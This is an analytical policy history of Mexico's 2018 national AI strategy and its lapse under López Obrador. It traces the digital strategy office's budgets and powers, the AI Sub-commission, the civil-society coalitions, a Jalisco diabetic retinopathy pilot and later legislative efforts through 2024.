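# What happened to Mexico's 2018 AI strategy after López Obrador took office

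## What the 2018 strategy had put in place by the handover

In March 2018 the government of Mexico published a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), the first in Latin America. President Enrique Peña Nieto was in the last year of his six-year term and could not stand again. Andrés Manuel López Obrador won the election on 1 July and took office on 1 December, after which federal work on the strategy stopped. On 30 November, the old government's last day, Mexico had a strategy of five actions, an AI body inside a federal commission, a set of principles for federal agencies and a coalition of outside organisations. Legally, the next president could undo almost all of this without Congress.

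The fullest account by people who did the work is *Mexico* (Zapata and Gomez-Mont, 2020), a policy brief for the development bank CAF. Zapata led the effort from the government side, and Gomez-Mont heads C Minds, a Mexican policy organisation that advised on it. Their account is indispensable, but both had a stake in the strategy. In an article for the website Apolitical, they also wrongly place the election in the spring of 2018, very soon after the strategy's publication. The government had more than three months between publication and the vote, and another five before the inauguration. It was still publishing AI documents in November.

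### The digital strategy office and its advisers

The federal unit in charge was the Coordinación de Estrategia Digital Nacional (CEDN), or digital strategy office, in the Office of the President. *Análisis de la Estrategia Digital Nacional, 2013-2018* (López Galván, 2019), a master's thesis at Mexico's national university, dates its creation to 2013. Its main task, according to the OECD's *Governance for sustainable and inclusive digital government*, was to oversee and coordinate the National Digital Strategy, the government's general plan for digital policy in public services, the economy, education, health and dealings with citizens. AI was a late addition to this work. By 19 March 2018, the office's coordinator was Yolanda Martinez Mancilla, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain* (2018), a panel programme from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

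The National Digital Strategy had some support in statute. Martinez (2018), in *Estado digital, el momento de las grandes decisiones*, a set of slides from that September, described it as one element of a digital inclusion policy that the law required. The strategy's office had a weaker legal basis. *Estrategia Digital Nacional*, an audit of the office's 2017 work by Mexico's federal audit office, the Auditoría Superior de la Federación (ASF), traces its powers to the internal regulation of the Office of the President, which let it guide ministries, make recommendations to them and follow up on what they did. Presidents issue such regulations and can rewrite them. The law would therefore have required an incoming president to have some sort of digital strategy, but not to keep this office or have a policy on AI.

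C Minds was one of two outside advisers. The other was Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that also ranks governments by their readiness to use AI. Its index placed Mexico 22nd in 2018. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, cites this ranking, but Oxford Insights had just advised the Mexican government when it published it. The group involved in AI policy was small. Tecnológico de Monterrey's *Inteligencia artificial, lista para automatizar nuestro mundo* describes a policy meeting on big data and AI that included C Minds, Oxford Insights, the digital strategy office, the British Embassy, the Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence and the university's school of government.

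### The consultants' report

Later accounts tend to confuse two documents from 2018, the consultants' report "Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico: Harnessing the AI Revolution" and the strategy that the Office of the President published. The Mexican and British governments commissioned the report from Oxford Insights and C Minds through Britain's Prosperity Fund. Its advice was not binding.

Zapata and Gomez-Mont say that the report drew on more than 80 Mexican experts. C Minds told Malta Business Weekly that 68 experts were interviewed. The numbers may differ because some experts contributed without being interviewed.

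The recommendations covered five areas, and DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, a summary from George Washington University, sets them out:

- Governance and public services: an AI steering group, and an Office for AI to help carry out the national strategy across departments.
- Research and development: a national AI research centre, closer ties between universities and industry, reform of intellectual property law, and a "data sandbox" in which researchers and companies could share data.
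- Skills and education: training for civil servants, computational thinking in schools, and more master's and doctoral places in AI and data science.
- Data infrastructure: continued open data, datasets that represent Mexico, and updated privacy law.
- Ethics and regulation: an AI ethics council to issue guidelines and quality marks, and a review of competition law to take account of the value of data.

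Several of these needed legislation, and others needed permanent public money. A government with a few months left could deliver neither easily.

According to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, the report was ready before the March 2018 strategy and laid the foundation for it. But the Maltese interview dates the report to June, three months after the strategy. Both could be right if the government worked from a draft or early findings, though neither account includes that explanation.

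### The five actions of the strategy

The strategy itself is harder to examine than the report. The OECD and CAF could not obtain the strategy's text when they surveyed the region's AI strategies, and the OECD's *LAC Artificial Intelligence strategies* relies on what people involved had since written. Its list of the five actions closely follows Zapata and Gomez-Mont's, so the two lists count as a single source.

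The first action was to build an inclusive governance framework through an AI Sub-commission. The Office of the President would lead it, and industry, civil society, universities and some local governments would have official seats. It would set the direction of Mexican AI initiatives and coordinate them across the federal administration. The government created the sub-commission within the Comisión Intersecretarial para el Desarrollo del Gobierno Electrónico (CIDGE), the inter-ministry commission on electronic government, which already had sub-commissions on open data and on the interoperability of government systems.

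The second action concerned demand. The national chamber of the telecommunications industry was to document how companies used AI and what they needed, while the government identified good practice in its own agencies. Neither account reports the findings.

Under the third, the government would open the report's medium- and long-term recommendations to public consultation. The short-term recommendations were left out, presumably because officials meant to handle those themselves. The coalition IA2030Mx, rather than the government, ran a consultation as one of its first acts. C Minds told Malta Business Weekly that the coalition had carried out a national AI survey with more than 1,500 respondents and every state represented, which was probably the same exercise. DataGovHub records that the government did not consult the public on its AI strategy. The accounts differ mostly in their terms,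 because DataGovHub treats the consultants' report as "the strategy" and asks whether the government itself held a consultation.

The fourth action was to support Mexican leadership on AI in international forums, including the OECD, the G20 and the D9, a group of digitally advanced governments. Zapata and Gomez-Mont report that Mexico initiated a working group of 34 countries at the United Nations and led the emerging technologies group in GEALC, the network of Latin American and Caribbean digital government agencies. Such roles raise a country's standing but create no domestic obligations.

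The fifth action was to promote continuity through changes of administration by working with all interested parties towards an official national AI policy. The officials had therefore foreseen that a change of government could disrupt the work. But they responded by proposing a further process, and assumed the next government would want to take part. The action also implies that the March document's writers did not yet consider it an official national policy. The summaries mention no bill, budget line or deadline that would have kept the work going after 1 December.

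### The coalition and the November principles

IA2030Mx was the only creation that could survive without the federal government. It dates from 2018, and its founders came from industry, civil society, universities and the public sector. The OECD's database entry on the coalition's later agenda, *Mexican National AI Agenda*, lists nine founding institutions and describes IA2030Mx as a citizen coalition. Zapata and Gomez-Mont give the number as ten and say the government launched it in partnership with the others. By their count, it had more than 110 participants by 2020. C Minds co-founded and co-led the coalition, which gave C Minds a platform that did not depend on a federal contract.

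In November 2018, weeks before the handover, the government published general principles for AI in the federal administration and a guide for analysing the impact of AI systems. Both drew on Canadian models. The OECD's database entry for them, *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems*, lists three responsible bodies: the digital strategy office, the AI Sub-commission and the Secretaría de la Función Pública, the ministry in charge of the civil service. This listing is the best sign that the Sub-commission did some work.

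The principles had five aims. Agencies should monitor and evaluate the effects of their AI systems. They should explain to users how a system reached a decision, and what benefits and risks came with it. They should also build privacy controls and consent into the design, reduce the risk of discriminatory bias from the data, and let people dispute a system's decisions. The list was fairly complete for 2018, but the OECD entry classes the principles as self-regulation, lists the budget as "not applicable" and records no evaluation. It seems an agency would have faced no penalty for ignoring the guide.

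### What held each piece in place

The instruments themselves seem inconsistent with Zapata and Gomez-Mont's claim that these actions made it possible to build the legal bases for AI governance in the public sector.

| Item | What held it in place | Budget | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital strategy office | Regulation of the Office of the President | 20.9 million pesos in 2017 | The president, by rewriting the regulation |
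| 2018 report | Nothing; it was advice | Paid for through the UK Prosperity Fund | Nobody, but any government could ignore it |
| 2018 AI strategy | Publication by the Office of the President | None in the participants' or the OECD's summary | The president, by not pursuing it |
| AI Sub-commission | Its place in CIDGE, which rests on a 2005 executive agreement | None in either summary | The ministries in CIDGE, all under the president |
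| Public consultation | Goodwill of IA2030Mx | None in either summary | Its organisers |
| November 2018 principles and guide | Guideline, which the OECD classes as self-regulation | "Not applicable" | Any later government, by withdrawing or neglecting them |
| IA2030Mx | Goodwill of its members | None in either summary | Its members |

The Sub-commission comes closest to having a legal basis. The agreement that created its parent commission, CIDGE, appeared in the official gazette on 9 December 2005 and made CIDGE permanent, so a new president would inherit it. ASF found that the digital strategy office attended CIDGE only as a permanent guest, which allowed it to comment on proposals but not to coordinate how ministries issued them or carried them out. In September 2013 the office had asked the civil service ministry to let it use CIDGE for coordination, but ASF found no evidence that anyone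 then tried to amend the 2005 agreement to allow this. The audit covers 2017, the year before the AI Sub-commission existed, so the agreement may have been amended later, though none of the accounts of the Sub-commission mentions an amendment. If it was not amended, the Office of the President was leading an AI body inside a commission where its own digital unit could only comment.

In the same passage, Zapata and Gomez-Mont make a more convincing claim about incentives outside government. The coalition gave companies, universities and civil society groups a reason to keep going whatever the next president did.

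### The audit of the digital strategy office

The auditors found that the office responsible for carrying out the AI strategy had left few records of its work, though they did not look at AI.

The office told ASF that in 2017 it had helped to develop 15 digital policy tools with 16 federal bodies. The auditors could confirm its part in three: a cybersecurity strategy, an update to the open data guide and a revision of the federal rules on information technology. For the other 12, the documents did not establish what the office had done. It supplied a website and a protocol for the 911 emergency app, and only a draft with comments for several regulations. All 58 tools from 2014 to 2017 were published and in operation, but the office's role in 55 of them was undocumented.

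The handover may explain some of that gap. The auditors based their table on the undocumented tools on a letter from the office dated 28 January 2019, eight weeks into the new government, and staff who had just arrived may not have known where their predecessors kept records.

That explanation does not account for the measurement problems, which were older. In her September 2018 slides, Martinez reported 94% progress on the 69 lines of action of the National Digital Strategy. ASF found the same figure on the government's tracking platform, with 65 lines complete and four under way, but the office could not produce any criteria for deciding when a line was complete. The government had also chosen a digitalisation index to judge the strategy's effects. Mexico scored 42.55 in 2013, tenth among 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries, and the target for 2018 was 59.29. Nobody calculated the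 index again between 2014 and 2017. In October 2018 the office began arranging a new study and planned an agreement with CAF to assess progress on the index. The parties were due to sign the agreement on 30 November, the last day of the term, but never did.

In 2016 the OECD advised Mexico to keep its governance structure for open data in order to secure lasting political support and funding. The recommendations that the office reported issuing in response, in 2017, dealt with file formats, character encoding and duplicate entries. These were useful, but they did not address political support or funding, and the AI strategy raised the same problem a year later.

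The auditors finished their work on 28 January 2019 and made 13 recommendations, including that the Office of the President write down its procedures for guiding ministries and find a way to measure results. López Obrador was in office by then, so the recommendations went to his staff.

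## What the López Obrador government did with the office and the AI work, 2018–2024

The new government does not seem to have announced that it was dropping the 2018 AI strategy. Eleven months after the inauguration, Zepeda (2019) wrote in *Fourth Industrial Revolution*, an article for the start-up news site Contxto, that nobody knew how López Obrador would handle it. Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024) reported in *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* that the strategy's text was no longer on any government website, and they relied on a copy from earlier research.

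The AI work lapsed under López Obrador while the digital strategy office that had run it grew stronger. The office kept its name and its place in the Office of the President, spent more in 2020 than in 2018, and gained powers it had lacked under Peña Nieto. A common explanation for the lapse, that the new president dismantled the office, is wrong.

### The office's budget and powers

The finance ministry's annual accounts, the Secretaría de Hacienda's *Cuenta Pública 2018*, *Cuenta Pública 2019* and *Cuenta Pública 2020*, show that the office's actual spending rose. Legislators had approved 21.4 million pesos for 2018 and only 12.3 million for 2020, a 42% cut that makes the story of a dismantled office look plausible.

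| Year | Digital strategy office, approved (million pesos) | Digital strategy office, spent (million pesos) | Whole Office of the President, spent (million pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21.4 | 21.6 | 3,682 |
| 2019 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 721 |
| 2020 | 12.3 | 26.6 | 524 |

During 2020 the office's budget gained 24.2 million pesos in additions and lost 12.6 million in cuts. After smaller transfers, the office ended the year with more than twice its original budget. It spent 23% more than in 2018, without adjusting for inflation. The accounts do not show what the extra money was spent on.

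Spending by the Office of the President as a whole fell by 86% over the same two years. About three-fifths of the fall came from the presidential guard and the presidential air transport unit, which together spent 1,956 million pesos in 2018 and nothing in 2020. Some policy units closed too, including the Office's small unit for science, technology and innovation, which spent 8.3 million pesos in 2018, 0.8 million in 2019 and nothing in 2020. The accounts therefore do show a dismantled technology unit, but it was a different one. The Office's total spending then levelled off, at 515 million pesos in the *Cuenta Pública 2021* and 519 million in the *Cuenta Pública 2023*.

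The digital strategy office was always small. By contrast, the Secretaría de Hacienda's *Presupuesto de Egresos de la Federación 2025* (2025) gave 3,010 million pesos to the digital agency that President Claudia Sheinbaum's government later created, although that agency also handles telecommunications.

The accounts record money but not staff positions, so it is unclear how many people worked in the office or how many of those who knew the AI strategy stayed. Yolanda Martinez was the coordinator in 2018, and by August 2021 Carlos Emiliano Calderón Mercado held the post.

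Calderón Mercado had more authority than Martinez. Under Peña Nieto, the interior minister and the civil service minister issued the revised federal rules on information technology, in the Secretaría de la Función Pública's *Acuerdo por el que se modifican las políticas y disposiciones* (2016). Calderón Mercado issued the new rules himself on 6 September 2021, in the Coordinación de Estrategia Digital Nacional's *Acuerdo por el que se emiten las políticas y disposiciones* (2021), and on the same day published a National Digital Strategy that federal agencies had to follow.

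The legal footing was as weak as before, since the office's powers still came from the internal regulation of the Office of the President.

### What became of the AI Sub-commission

CIDGE, the AI Sub-commission's parent body, lasted four years after the change of government. López Obrador abolished it through the Presidencia de la República's *Decreto por el que se crea la Comisión Intersecretarial de Tecnologías* (2023), which he signed in November 2022 and published on 10 January 2023. The decree repealed the 2005 agreement that established CIDGE and created a permanent commission on information technology and information security.

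The new commission corrected a weakness that federal auditors had identified in 2017, which was that the digital strategy office attended CIDGE only as a guest. The head of the office now chaired the commission and held the casting vote. The commission's decisions bound its 31 voting members, most of whom were heads of information technology in ministries and large public bodies. This gave the office real power to coordinate their work, but it no longer had an AI policy.

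The decree does not mention AI or the AI Sub-commission. CIDGE's existing instruments and pending business stayed in force where they did not conflict with the decree, until the new commission ratified, changed or repealed them. The November 2018 principles for federal agencies may therefore have formally remained in force after the body that helped to write them ceased to exist. The OECD's entry for the *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems* leaves their end date blank. There is no sign that the Sub-commission did anything after 2018, and it had probably stopped functioning long before CIDGE was replaced.

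The new commission could have revived it, since the decree allowed sub-commissions and working groups, though without new money. A follow-up agreement that April (Presidencia de la República, 2023) suggests that the commission did start work. But industry, civil society and universities were no longer promised official seats. Their representatives could attend by invitation and speak, but not vote.

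For four years, López Obrador's officials had a permanent inter-ministry commission that already included an AI body on paper. They did not need a law or decree to convene it.

### The National Digital Strategy 2021–2024

The government took almost three years of its six-year term to publish its general digital plan, the Coordinación de Estrategia Digital Nacional's *Acuerdo por el que se expide la Estrategia Digital Nacional 2021-2024* (2021). The plan's nine specific objectives fall under two lines of action, digital policy within the federal administration and "social digital policy", which mainly means extending internet coverage to poor and remote areas.

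Much of the first line concerns buying and sharing software. Agencies were to standardise their purchases with the finance ministry, publish their contracts, draw up an inventory of equipment and services, and reuse one another's code. A central body was to review whether new projects were technically and economically justified. Free software took priority, which the government's austerity law already required where it could do the job.

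Five principles guide the plan: austerity, fighting corruption, efficient digital processes, information security and technological sovereignty. It treats technological independence as freedom from suppliers' arbitrary conditions, and technological autonomy as the government's ability to build solutions with its own technical staff.

AI does not appear in these principles or in the plan's mission, vision or two general objectives. It is also missing from the list of subjects covered by the plan's nine specific objectives, which includes connectivity, digital inclusion, open standards and information security. The closest the plan comes to mentioning AI is a phrase about the transparency of code and algorithms, which would apply to any government software.

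The omission predated September 2021. Earlier that year, the advisory council of the Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones (IFT), the autonomous telecommunications regulator, had checked whether AI featured in the actions that the digital strategy office announced for preparing its strategy. IFT's *Recomendaciones que emite el Consejo Consultivo del Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones* reports that none of them provided for designing AI policy or regulation, or for coordinated and continuous work on AI. The council dates the announcement to 2018, which would mean December if the new government wrote it. The finding covers only the preparations, but together with the finished plan it suggests that AI was off the office's agenda from early on.

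The council thought this a mistake because many authorities, in different branches and levels of government, would have to act together on AI. It said universities and companies were promoting their own initiatives, but these were insufficient without steady government involvement. Although the council was a specialist body advising a federal regulator, it left the March 2018 strategy out of its summary of earlier Mexican work on AI, three years after the strategy was published. It instead credited civil society, universities, industry and government representatives with outlining a national strategy in 2019.

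### The government's reasons

The government explained its digital priorities but not why AI was absent from them. It argued mainly that the state first had to connect the large part of the population that had no internet, because private investors had little interest in the places where those people lived. The plan quotes the president's slogan, "for the good of all, the poor first".

The plan also says that earlier governments used the "fashion" for digitalisation as a pretext for squandering public money out of sight. According to the plan, officials bought equipment and systems indiscriminately and justified this by saying that technology would otherwise become obsolete. It also says that computerising a procedure does not in itself improve it.

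The passage in the plan that alleges waste contains no cases or figures to support the charge. The audit of the office's 2017 work gives it some indirect support, but the auditors found failures in record-keeping and measurement, not corruption.

The other reason was technological sovereignty, which the plan defines as the nation's power to choose its digital policy without outside interference. This probably counted against the 2018 AI strategy in particular, because it had British funding and advice.

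Even so, the office could have kept some of the 2018 work. The November principles and impact guide had no budget to cut. The guide made agencies examine an AI system's effects before adopting it, which could have helped a government that suspected suppliers of overselling technology.

### The critics' reading

Dussauge Laguna and Aguilar Arévalo (2021), in *Populismo, retrocesos democráticos y administraciones públicas*, argue that austerity only partly explains López Obrador's reforms, which also turned his distrust of federal institutions and their staff into policy. Using press figures from 2019, they count more than 440,000 dismissals across the federal government, about nine in ten of them of temporary staff. They say the government gave no detailed operational justification for the cuts and did not explain how it would protect the capacity of the affected agencies. They rely on official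 documents and journalism from the government's first three years, and start from the premise that the president was a populist.

Their argument about lost capacity fits the transport and communications ministry better than it fits the digital strategy office. In May 2019 the ministry's undersecretariat for communications published conclusions from a discussion of AI with universities, companies, civil society and all three levels of government. According to Ricaurte and colleagues, these called for a roadmap naming those responsible, an index of technological maturity with deadlines, suitable regulation, and redress for people harmed by AI systems. The conclusions could have started a new AI policy under López Obrador, but they went no further after the undersecretariat disappeared in August 2020. Dussauge Laguna and Aguilar Arévalo say the government based the removal of several undersecretariats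 on an austerity decree issued that April.

Salma Jalife, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, was the undersecretary in 2019. She was well placed to know what had happened, but she also had reason to regard the abandoned exercise as valuable.

The digital strategy office also fits the critics' argument that populist governments tend to centralise decisions around the leader, which Dussauge Laguna and Aguilar Arévalo draw from research on populism. The unit was in the president's own office and gained authority over the ministries. That centralisation could have helped an AI policy if the president or his coordinator had wanted one.

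Ricaurte and colleagues fault the 2018 strategy for concentrating on commerce and industry. They also see no possibility that the next government would have built on it, because it came at the end of a presidential term and the two governments had such different political projects. That seems too strong, since a ministry in the new government was consulting on AI within six months of taking office. But the strategy's origins do seem to have given López Obrador's officials no political reason to rescue it.

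### Two other programmes from the Peña Nieto years

The change of government also affected digital work outside AI. El Universal reported in 2019 that the government had cancelled México Conectado, a programme that supplied internet connections to 101,000 public places such as schools, hospitals and government offices. The programme had a budget of 10,129 million pesos between 2013 and 2018. The ministry said that the contracts were expiring between February 2019 and 2021 and that the law did not allow it to extend them. Jalife, then undersecretary, said that the programme was still serving its users and that new tenders would follow.

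The new government declared internet access its digital priority, but let its predecessor's access programme expire and replaced it with its own. In 2019 it budgeted 622.8 million pesos for free internet under López Obrador's project, and in July the president announced a state company that would use the federal electricity utility's fibre-optic network. The 2018 AI strategy was also not renewed, but nothing replaced it.

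Cybersecurity is a closer parallel. The Peña Nieto government published Mexico's first national cybersecurity strategy in 2017, so its first year of implementation was an election year. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Mexico's National Cybersecurity Policy*, Devanny and Buchan (2024) conclude that López Obrador largely ignored the strategy and that his spending controls cancelled funds for improving cybersecurity. They credit his government with some progress in coordinating incident response and keeping a national register of incidents.

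The need for a cybersecurity policy was much more obvious than the need for an AI policy. Ransomware attacks were rising, and in 2022 a hacker group called Guacamaya broke into the defence ministry and leaked sensitive documents. Yet Devanny and Buchan found that the government did not respond in proportion to the threat. Since even this breach did not revive the neglected cybersecurity strategy, an AI strategy with no comparable crisis behind it had little chance.

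### AI diplomacy after 2018

International work fared best of the 2018 strategy's five actions. In May 2019 Mexico endorsed the OECD's principles on AI, which are non-binding standards for governments and developers. Mexicans had taken part in the preparatory work both before and after López Obrador took office. Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at the telecommunications regulator, reported on the first meeting of the OECD's AI expert group in September 2018 (Juárez Mojica 2018) and on its fourth, in Dubai in February 2019 (Juárez Mojica 2019). He could continue because the regulator was autonomous and its commissioners did not leave with the president. Another commissioner later reported on the fifth session of a working group on AI governance (Díaz González 2023).

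The regulator and the foreign ministry both continued Mexico's work on AI. The ministry, which answered to López Obrador, nominated Mexican experts to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, for 2020–2022 and 2022–2024. They sat on all four of its working groups, which covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. In 2023 the ministry also led consultations in the Americas on the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital cooperation.

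Devanny and Buchan describe the same split in cybersecurity, where Mexico participated actively and constructively abroad while policy stalled at home. They attribute this to the technocratic character of such diplomacy and to long-standing features of Mexican foreign policy. The explanation also fits AI well, since diplomats could endorse principles and nominate experts without needing a new domestic budget or asking any ministry to change how it used software.

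The link back to domestic policy was weak. An earlier advisory council had suggested that the telecommunications regulator promote the OECD's recommendations to other public bodies, a job that would have suited the digital strategy office in 2018. Several of the experts nominated by the foreign ministry helped write the August 2024 paper by Ricaurte and colleagues. The paper, addressed mainly to the next president, urged Mexico to adopt a national AI strategy with named institutions, budgets and indicators.

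### The fall in the readiness rankings

Commentators often sum up these years by citing Mexico's fall in Oxford Insights' AI readiness index. According to the Wilson Center, Mexico ranked 22nd in 2018 and 68th in what appears to be the 2023 edition. The center attributes the fall to the country's lack of a national vision or strategy for AI, which it says allowed other countries to overtake Mexico.

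The 46-place fall cannot support that conclusion alone, because the Wilson Center does not say how many countries each edition ranked or whether the scoring changed. If the earlier edition covered a few dozen governments and the later one most of the world, Mexico could have dropped a long way because newly added countries scored higher. New indicators could also have changed its position without any change in Mexico. A sound comparison would rank the same countries in both editions using the same scoring.

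A rank measures a country against others, so Mexico could have improved and still fallen. If the index awards points for having a national AI strategy, part of the drop simply reflects the lapse of Mexico's strategy. The figures are consistent with the Wilson Center's account, but they cannot show how much of the fall López Obrador caused.

Ricaurte and colleagues counted 43 AI initiatives in the two houses of Congress by August 2024, near the end of López Obrador's term, and found that Mexico still had no specific instrument for governing AI.

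## How C Minds and others carried on without federal leadership, 2019–2024

Several of the people behind the 2018 strategy kept working on AI after the federal government stopped. Between 2019 and 2024, they and others worked through a national coalition, a state government and Congress to produce two national agendas, a medical pilot, training courses and draft laws. None of these led to a federal AI policy. ILIA's *Ficha Mexico* (2024), the country profile in a Latin American AI index, recorded that Mexico still had no national strategy or policy. In the same edition, Mexico's score rose by 43 points for research and development and by 50 for adoption, so AI activity seems to have grown without a national policy.

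### IA2030Mx and the agenda of 2020

At the end of 2019, according to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, the coalition IA2030Mx began drafting recommendations for a national AI strategy from the bottom up. C Minds chaired the work, which six groups divided by subject: ethics; governance and public services; research and development; skills and education; data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity; and Mexicans abroad. Mexicans abroad are an unusual subject for a national AI plan, and their inclusion presumably reflected the number of Mexican researchers and engineers working in other countries.

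The coalition published its Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial (National AI Agenda) in late 2020. IFT's advisory council treated ethics and governance as one theme, so it counted five in the agenda. The OECD's database entry, *Mexican National AI Agenda*, lists all six.

It is less clear who was supposed to carry out the agenda. The OECD entry describes an action plan for government, universities, civil society and industry, and names "National AI Alliance (ANIA) and other actors" as its implementers. ANIA did not exist until 2023, so someone must have filled in or revised that answer years after publication. The entry puts the budget at €120,000 a year, roughly a tenth of what the digital strategy office spent in 2020. The coalition's board was supposed to report on progress. The results of an evaluation are not public.

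The entry also lists objectives for the agenda that repeat the five actions of the 2018 strategy almost word for word. Whoever completed the entry may have confused the two documents, or the coalition may have seen its agenda as a continuation of the government's strategy.

According to the OECD entry, the economy ministry shared responsibility for developing the agenda, but Ricaurte and colleagues found much less federal support. The agenda mentioned the backing of one official, then head of the economy ministry's global economic intelligence unit, and contributions from the foreign ministry. Ricaurte and colleagues' account is more specific and fits better with the fact that the federal government did not go on to adopt the agenda.

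Ricaurte and colleagues give five reasons for that:

- The relevant federal ministries were not broadly and formally involved.
- The coalition did not identify, from the start, a public body that would lead the work and answer for it over the long term.
- Few human rights experts took part, and few organisations representing people whom AI systems might harm.
- There was no action plan that assigned institutions, sought public money and provided for monitoring.
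- The British Embassy paid for the work, which led several people to question the legitimacy of a national strategy with foreign funding.

The coalition could have addressed the last three. It had little power over the others, because it could name a ministry to lead but could not make it accept. The funding and the choice of participants probably mattered less than the lack of federal interest, since even the communications ministry's 2019 consultation had produced no results.

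In 2020 Zapata and Gomez-Mont wrote that the coalition's work was "stronger than ever". They had some grounds for this, since its membership had grown about tenfold, it spoke at AI events with what they called a single voice, and its members were taking part in legislative initiatives. IFT's advisory council thought such efforts were not enough without the government. Both could be right, because a coalition can gain members while losing influence over the government, but on federal policy the next four years supported the council's view.

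Flores, in *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence*, credits the coalition with advancing research, training and international collaboration, but gives no examples or figures, which makes the claim hard to check. She also lists sustainable funding among the problems the coalition's universities had yet to solve. The agenda left little trace in government. Slides on the website of SECIHTI, the federal science ministry, mention it but mislabel it ANIA, the acronym of the later alliance.

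### C Minds in Jalisco

C Minds had more practical success with a state government. In 2019 the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) launched fAIr LAC, a programme to promote responsible AI in Latin America and the Caribbean. The bank set up one of the programme's four local hubs in Guadalajara, the capital of Jalisco, with C Minds, the state government and the local campus of Tecnológico de Monterrey. According to Salud Digital, a health technology site, the project began in 2020 and its backers planned for it to last three years.

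*Implementación de inteligencia artificial para mejorar la atención de la retinopatía diabética* (Tejerina, Pérez Cuevas and García Castro, 2023), a case study for the bank, describes the hub's work. The hub's accelerator programme had supported more than 21 start-ups. The hub also ran pilots on social problems such as school dropout, gender violence and late diagnosis of disease. The case study is about RETINA-IA, which screened people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness.

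Between August 2021 and March 2022, staff at three clinics photographed the retinas of 1,053 patients. Software graded the images, ophthalmologists checked them, and the team arranged hospital appointments for patients who needed them. The original plan was to recruit patients from the health centres' lists, but these were out of date, so doctors spread the word through WhatsApp groups and their own consultations. The average wait for a diagnosis fell from 14 days to one or two.

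The screening found that 54 patients, about 5%, had severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced grades. The project referred these 54 and another 187 with ungradable photographs to hospital, and 129 of the 241 kept the appointment. The study's summary overstates the findings when it reports that about 29% of patients arrived without knowing that they had a retinal condition, because that figure includes some 250 people who had lost an eye or whose photographs the specialists could not grade.

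The software missed 20 of the 306 patients who needed to see a specialist and wrongly referred 190 of the 747 who did not. But 252 of the 306 had ungradable photographs or a missing eye, so the low miss rate is weak evidence that the software could recognise serious disease.

The project also commissioned an estimate of the effects of offering the screening at seven clinics. It put the benefits over ten years at 9.5 times the costs, with higher productivity accounting for 95% of the benefits. It assumed eight patients a day at each clinic, while the pilot had managed between five and seven.

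RETINA-IA put some of the federal principles of November 2018 into practice. Its risk committee recommended tighter limits on who could open the patient database. The team also revised a consent form that had not covered the use of patients' data in later studies, including for training AI models.

Tejerina and colleagues write that the pilot was made possible by a well-defined problem, a suitable use for AI and the government's interest. Jalisco's government had its own AI directorate, and the state's development plan included AI among its tools for public health. C Minds thus made the most progress where it had the kind of government partner it had lost at the federal level, which supports the advisory council's view.

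Even in Jalisco, the pilot needed a permanent operator. The specialists hoped to hand it to the state's health ministry within about nine months, according to Tec de Monterrey. In 2023, Tejerina and colleagues wrote that expanding it would still require a public health policy and funding sources. The hub had no mandate over federal policy and did not change it.

### The bill for an AI agency

Legislation offered a way to give AI policy the legal basis it had lacked in 2018. In October 2023 the gazette of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, published a bill to create a Mexican Agency for the Development of Artificial Intelligence. Under the bill, as Flores describes it, the agency would have been a decentralised public body with technical and managerial autonomy. It would have written a national AI strategy, implemented a national policy, promoted AI in education, industry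 and science, and overseen responsible use. Its funding would have come from the federal budget, fees for services and donations.

A 14-member board, chaired by the president of Mexico and including representatives of ministries and other organisations, would have approved its programmes. Within six months, the board would also have had to set up permanent forums and working groups with experts, interested parties and the public.

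The bill would have fixed some weaknesses of the 2018 arrangements. An agency with its own statute and a line in the federal budget is much harder to abandon than a sub-commission, because a president needs Congress to abolish the agency. But the president would still have chaired its board, and an uninterested president could have left the agency idle, as López Obrador's government did with the AI Sub-commission.

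In her opening summary, Flores writes as if the agency had already been founded, but she later explains that the bill still had further stages to pass. By August 2024 the bill had changed nothing. The number of AI initiatives in the two houses suggests that legislators found it easier to introduce bills than to agree on one.

In March 2024 Centro México Digital, a think tank, invited 80 experts and decision-makers to a series of three forums on AI. Ricaurte and colleagues report that participants called for clear priorities and warned against rushed legislation. The forums produced ten non-binding principles on matters such as human oversight, auditability and support for small businesses.

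### Alejandra Lagunes and ANIA

The Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA) had the closest personal link to the Peña Nieto government. Alejandra Lagunes, who launched it in 2023 as a Green Party senator, had headed that government's digital strategy office before Yolanda Martinez. Her return to the subject gave AI policy a sponsor in Congress, though a senator has no authority over ministries.

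In 2023 ANIA held working groups on six subjects: public policy and rights, education and jobs, cybersecurity, gender and inclusion, infrastructure and data, and innovation and industry. It also supported UNESCO's assessment of Mexico's readiness for AI. *ANIA Mexico Use Case* (González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto, 2024), a study for CAF, reports that ANIA's AcademIA programme trained more than 3,000 people and that ANIA documented 14 AI projects. These figures do not show what the trainees did with their training.

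ANIA's main document was a proposed national AI agenda for 2024–2030, which it coordinated in collaboration with UNESCO, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, the OECD's policy database. It was meant for the next administration. According to Robles Belmont and Sued (2026), in *Imaginarios de la Inteligencia Artificial en México*, the proposal recommended that the government include AI in the National Development Plan and the National Digital Strategy, teach it at every level of education, and spend more on research into emerging technologies. It also recommended creating centres of excellence and controlled spaces for testing innovations in cybersecurity.

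Robles Belmont and Sued criticise the small role that ANIA gave the state. In their reading, the government would mostly attract private investment. Large-scale computing was not a priority, and the proposal relied more on public awareness than on regulation to limit harm. They conclude that the proposal treated AI as something for Mexico to adopt, and that this would favour foreign capital over local scientific capacity.

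Their comparison of ANIA's general agenda with two OECD papers is somewhat unfair, because one of the papers is specifically about national computing capacity and was bound to cover it in more detail. Ricaurte and colleagues also found specific recommendations on regulation, governance and indicators in ANIA's proposal. The point about public investment is stronger, since a country without its own computing capacity has to rent it, mostly from foreign companies.

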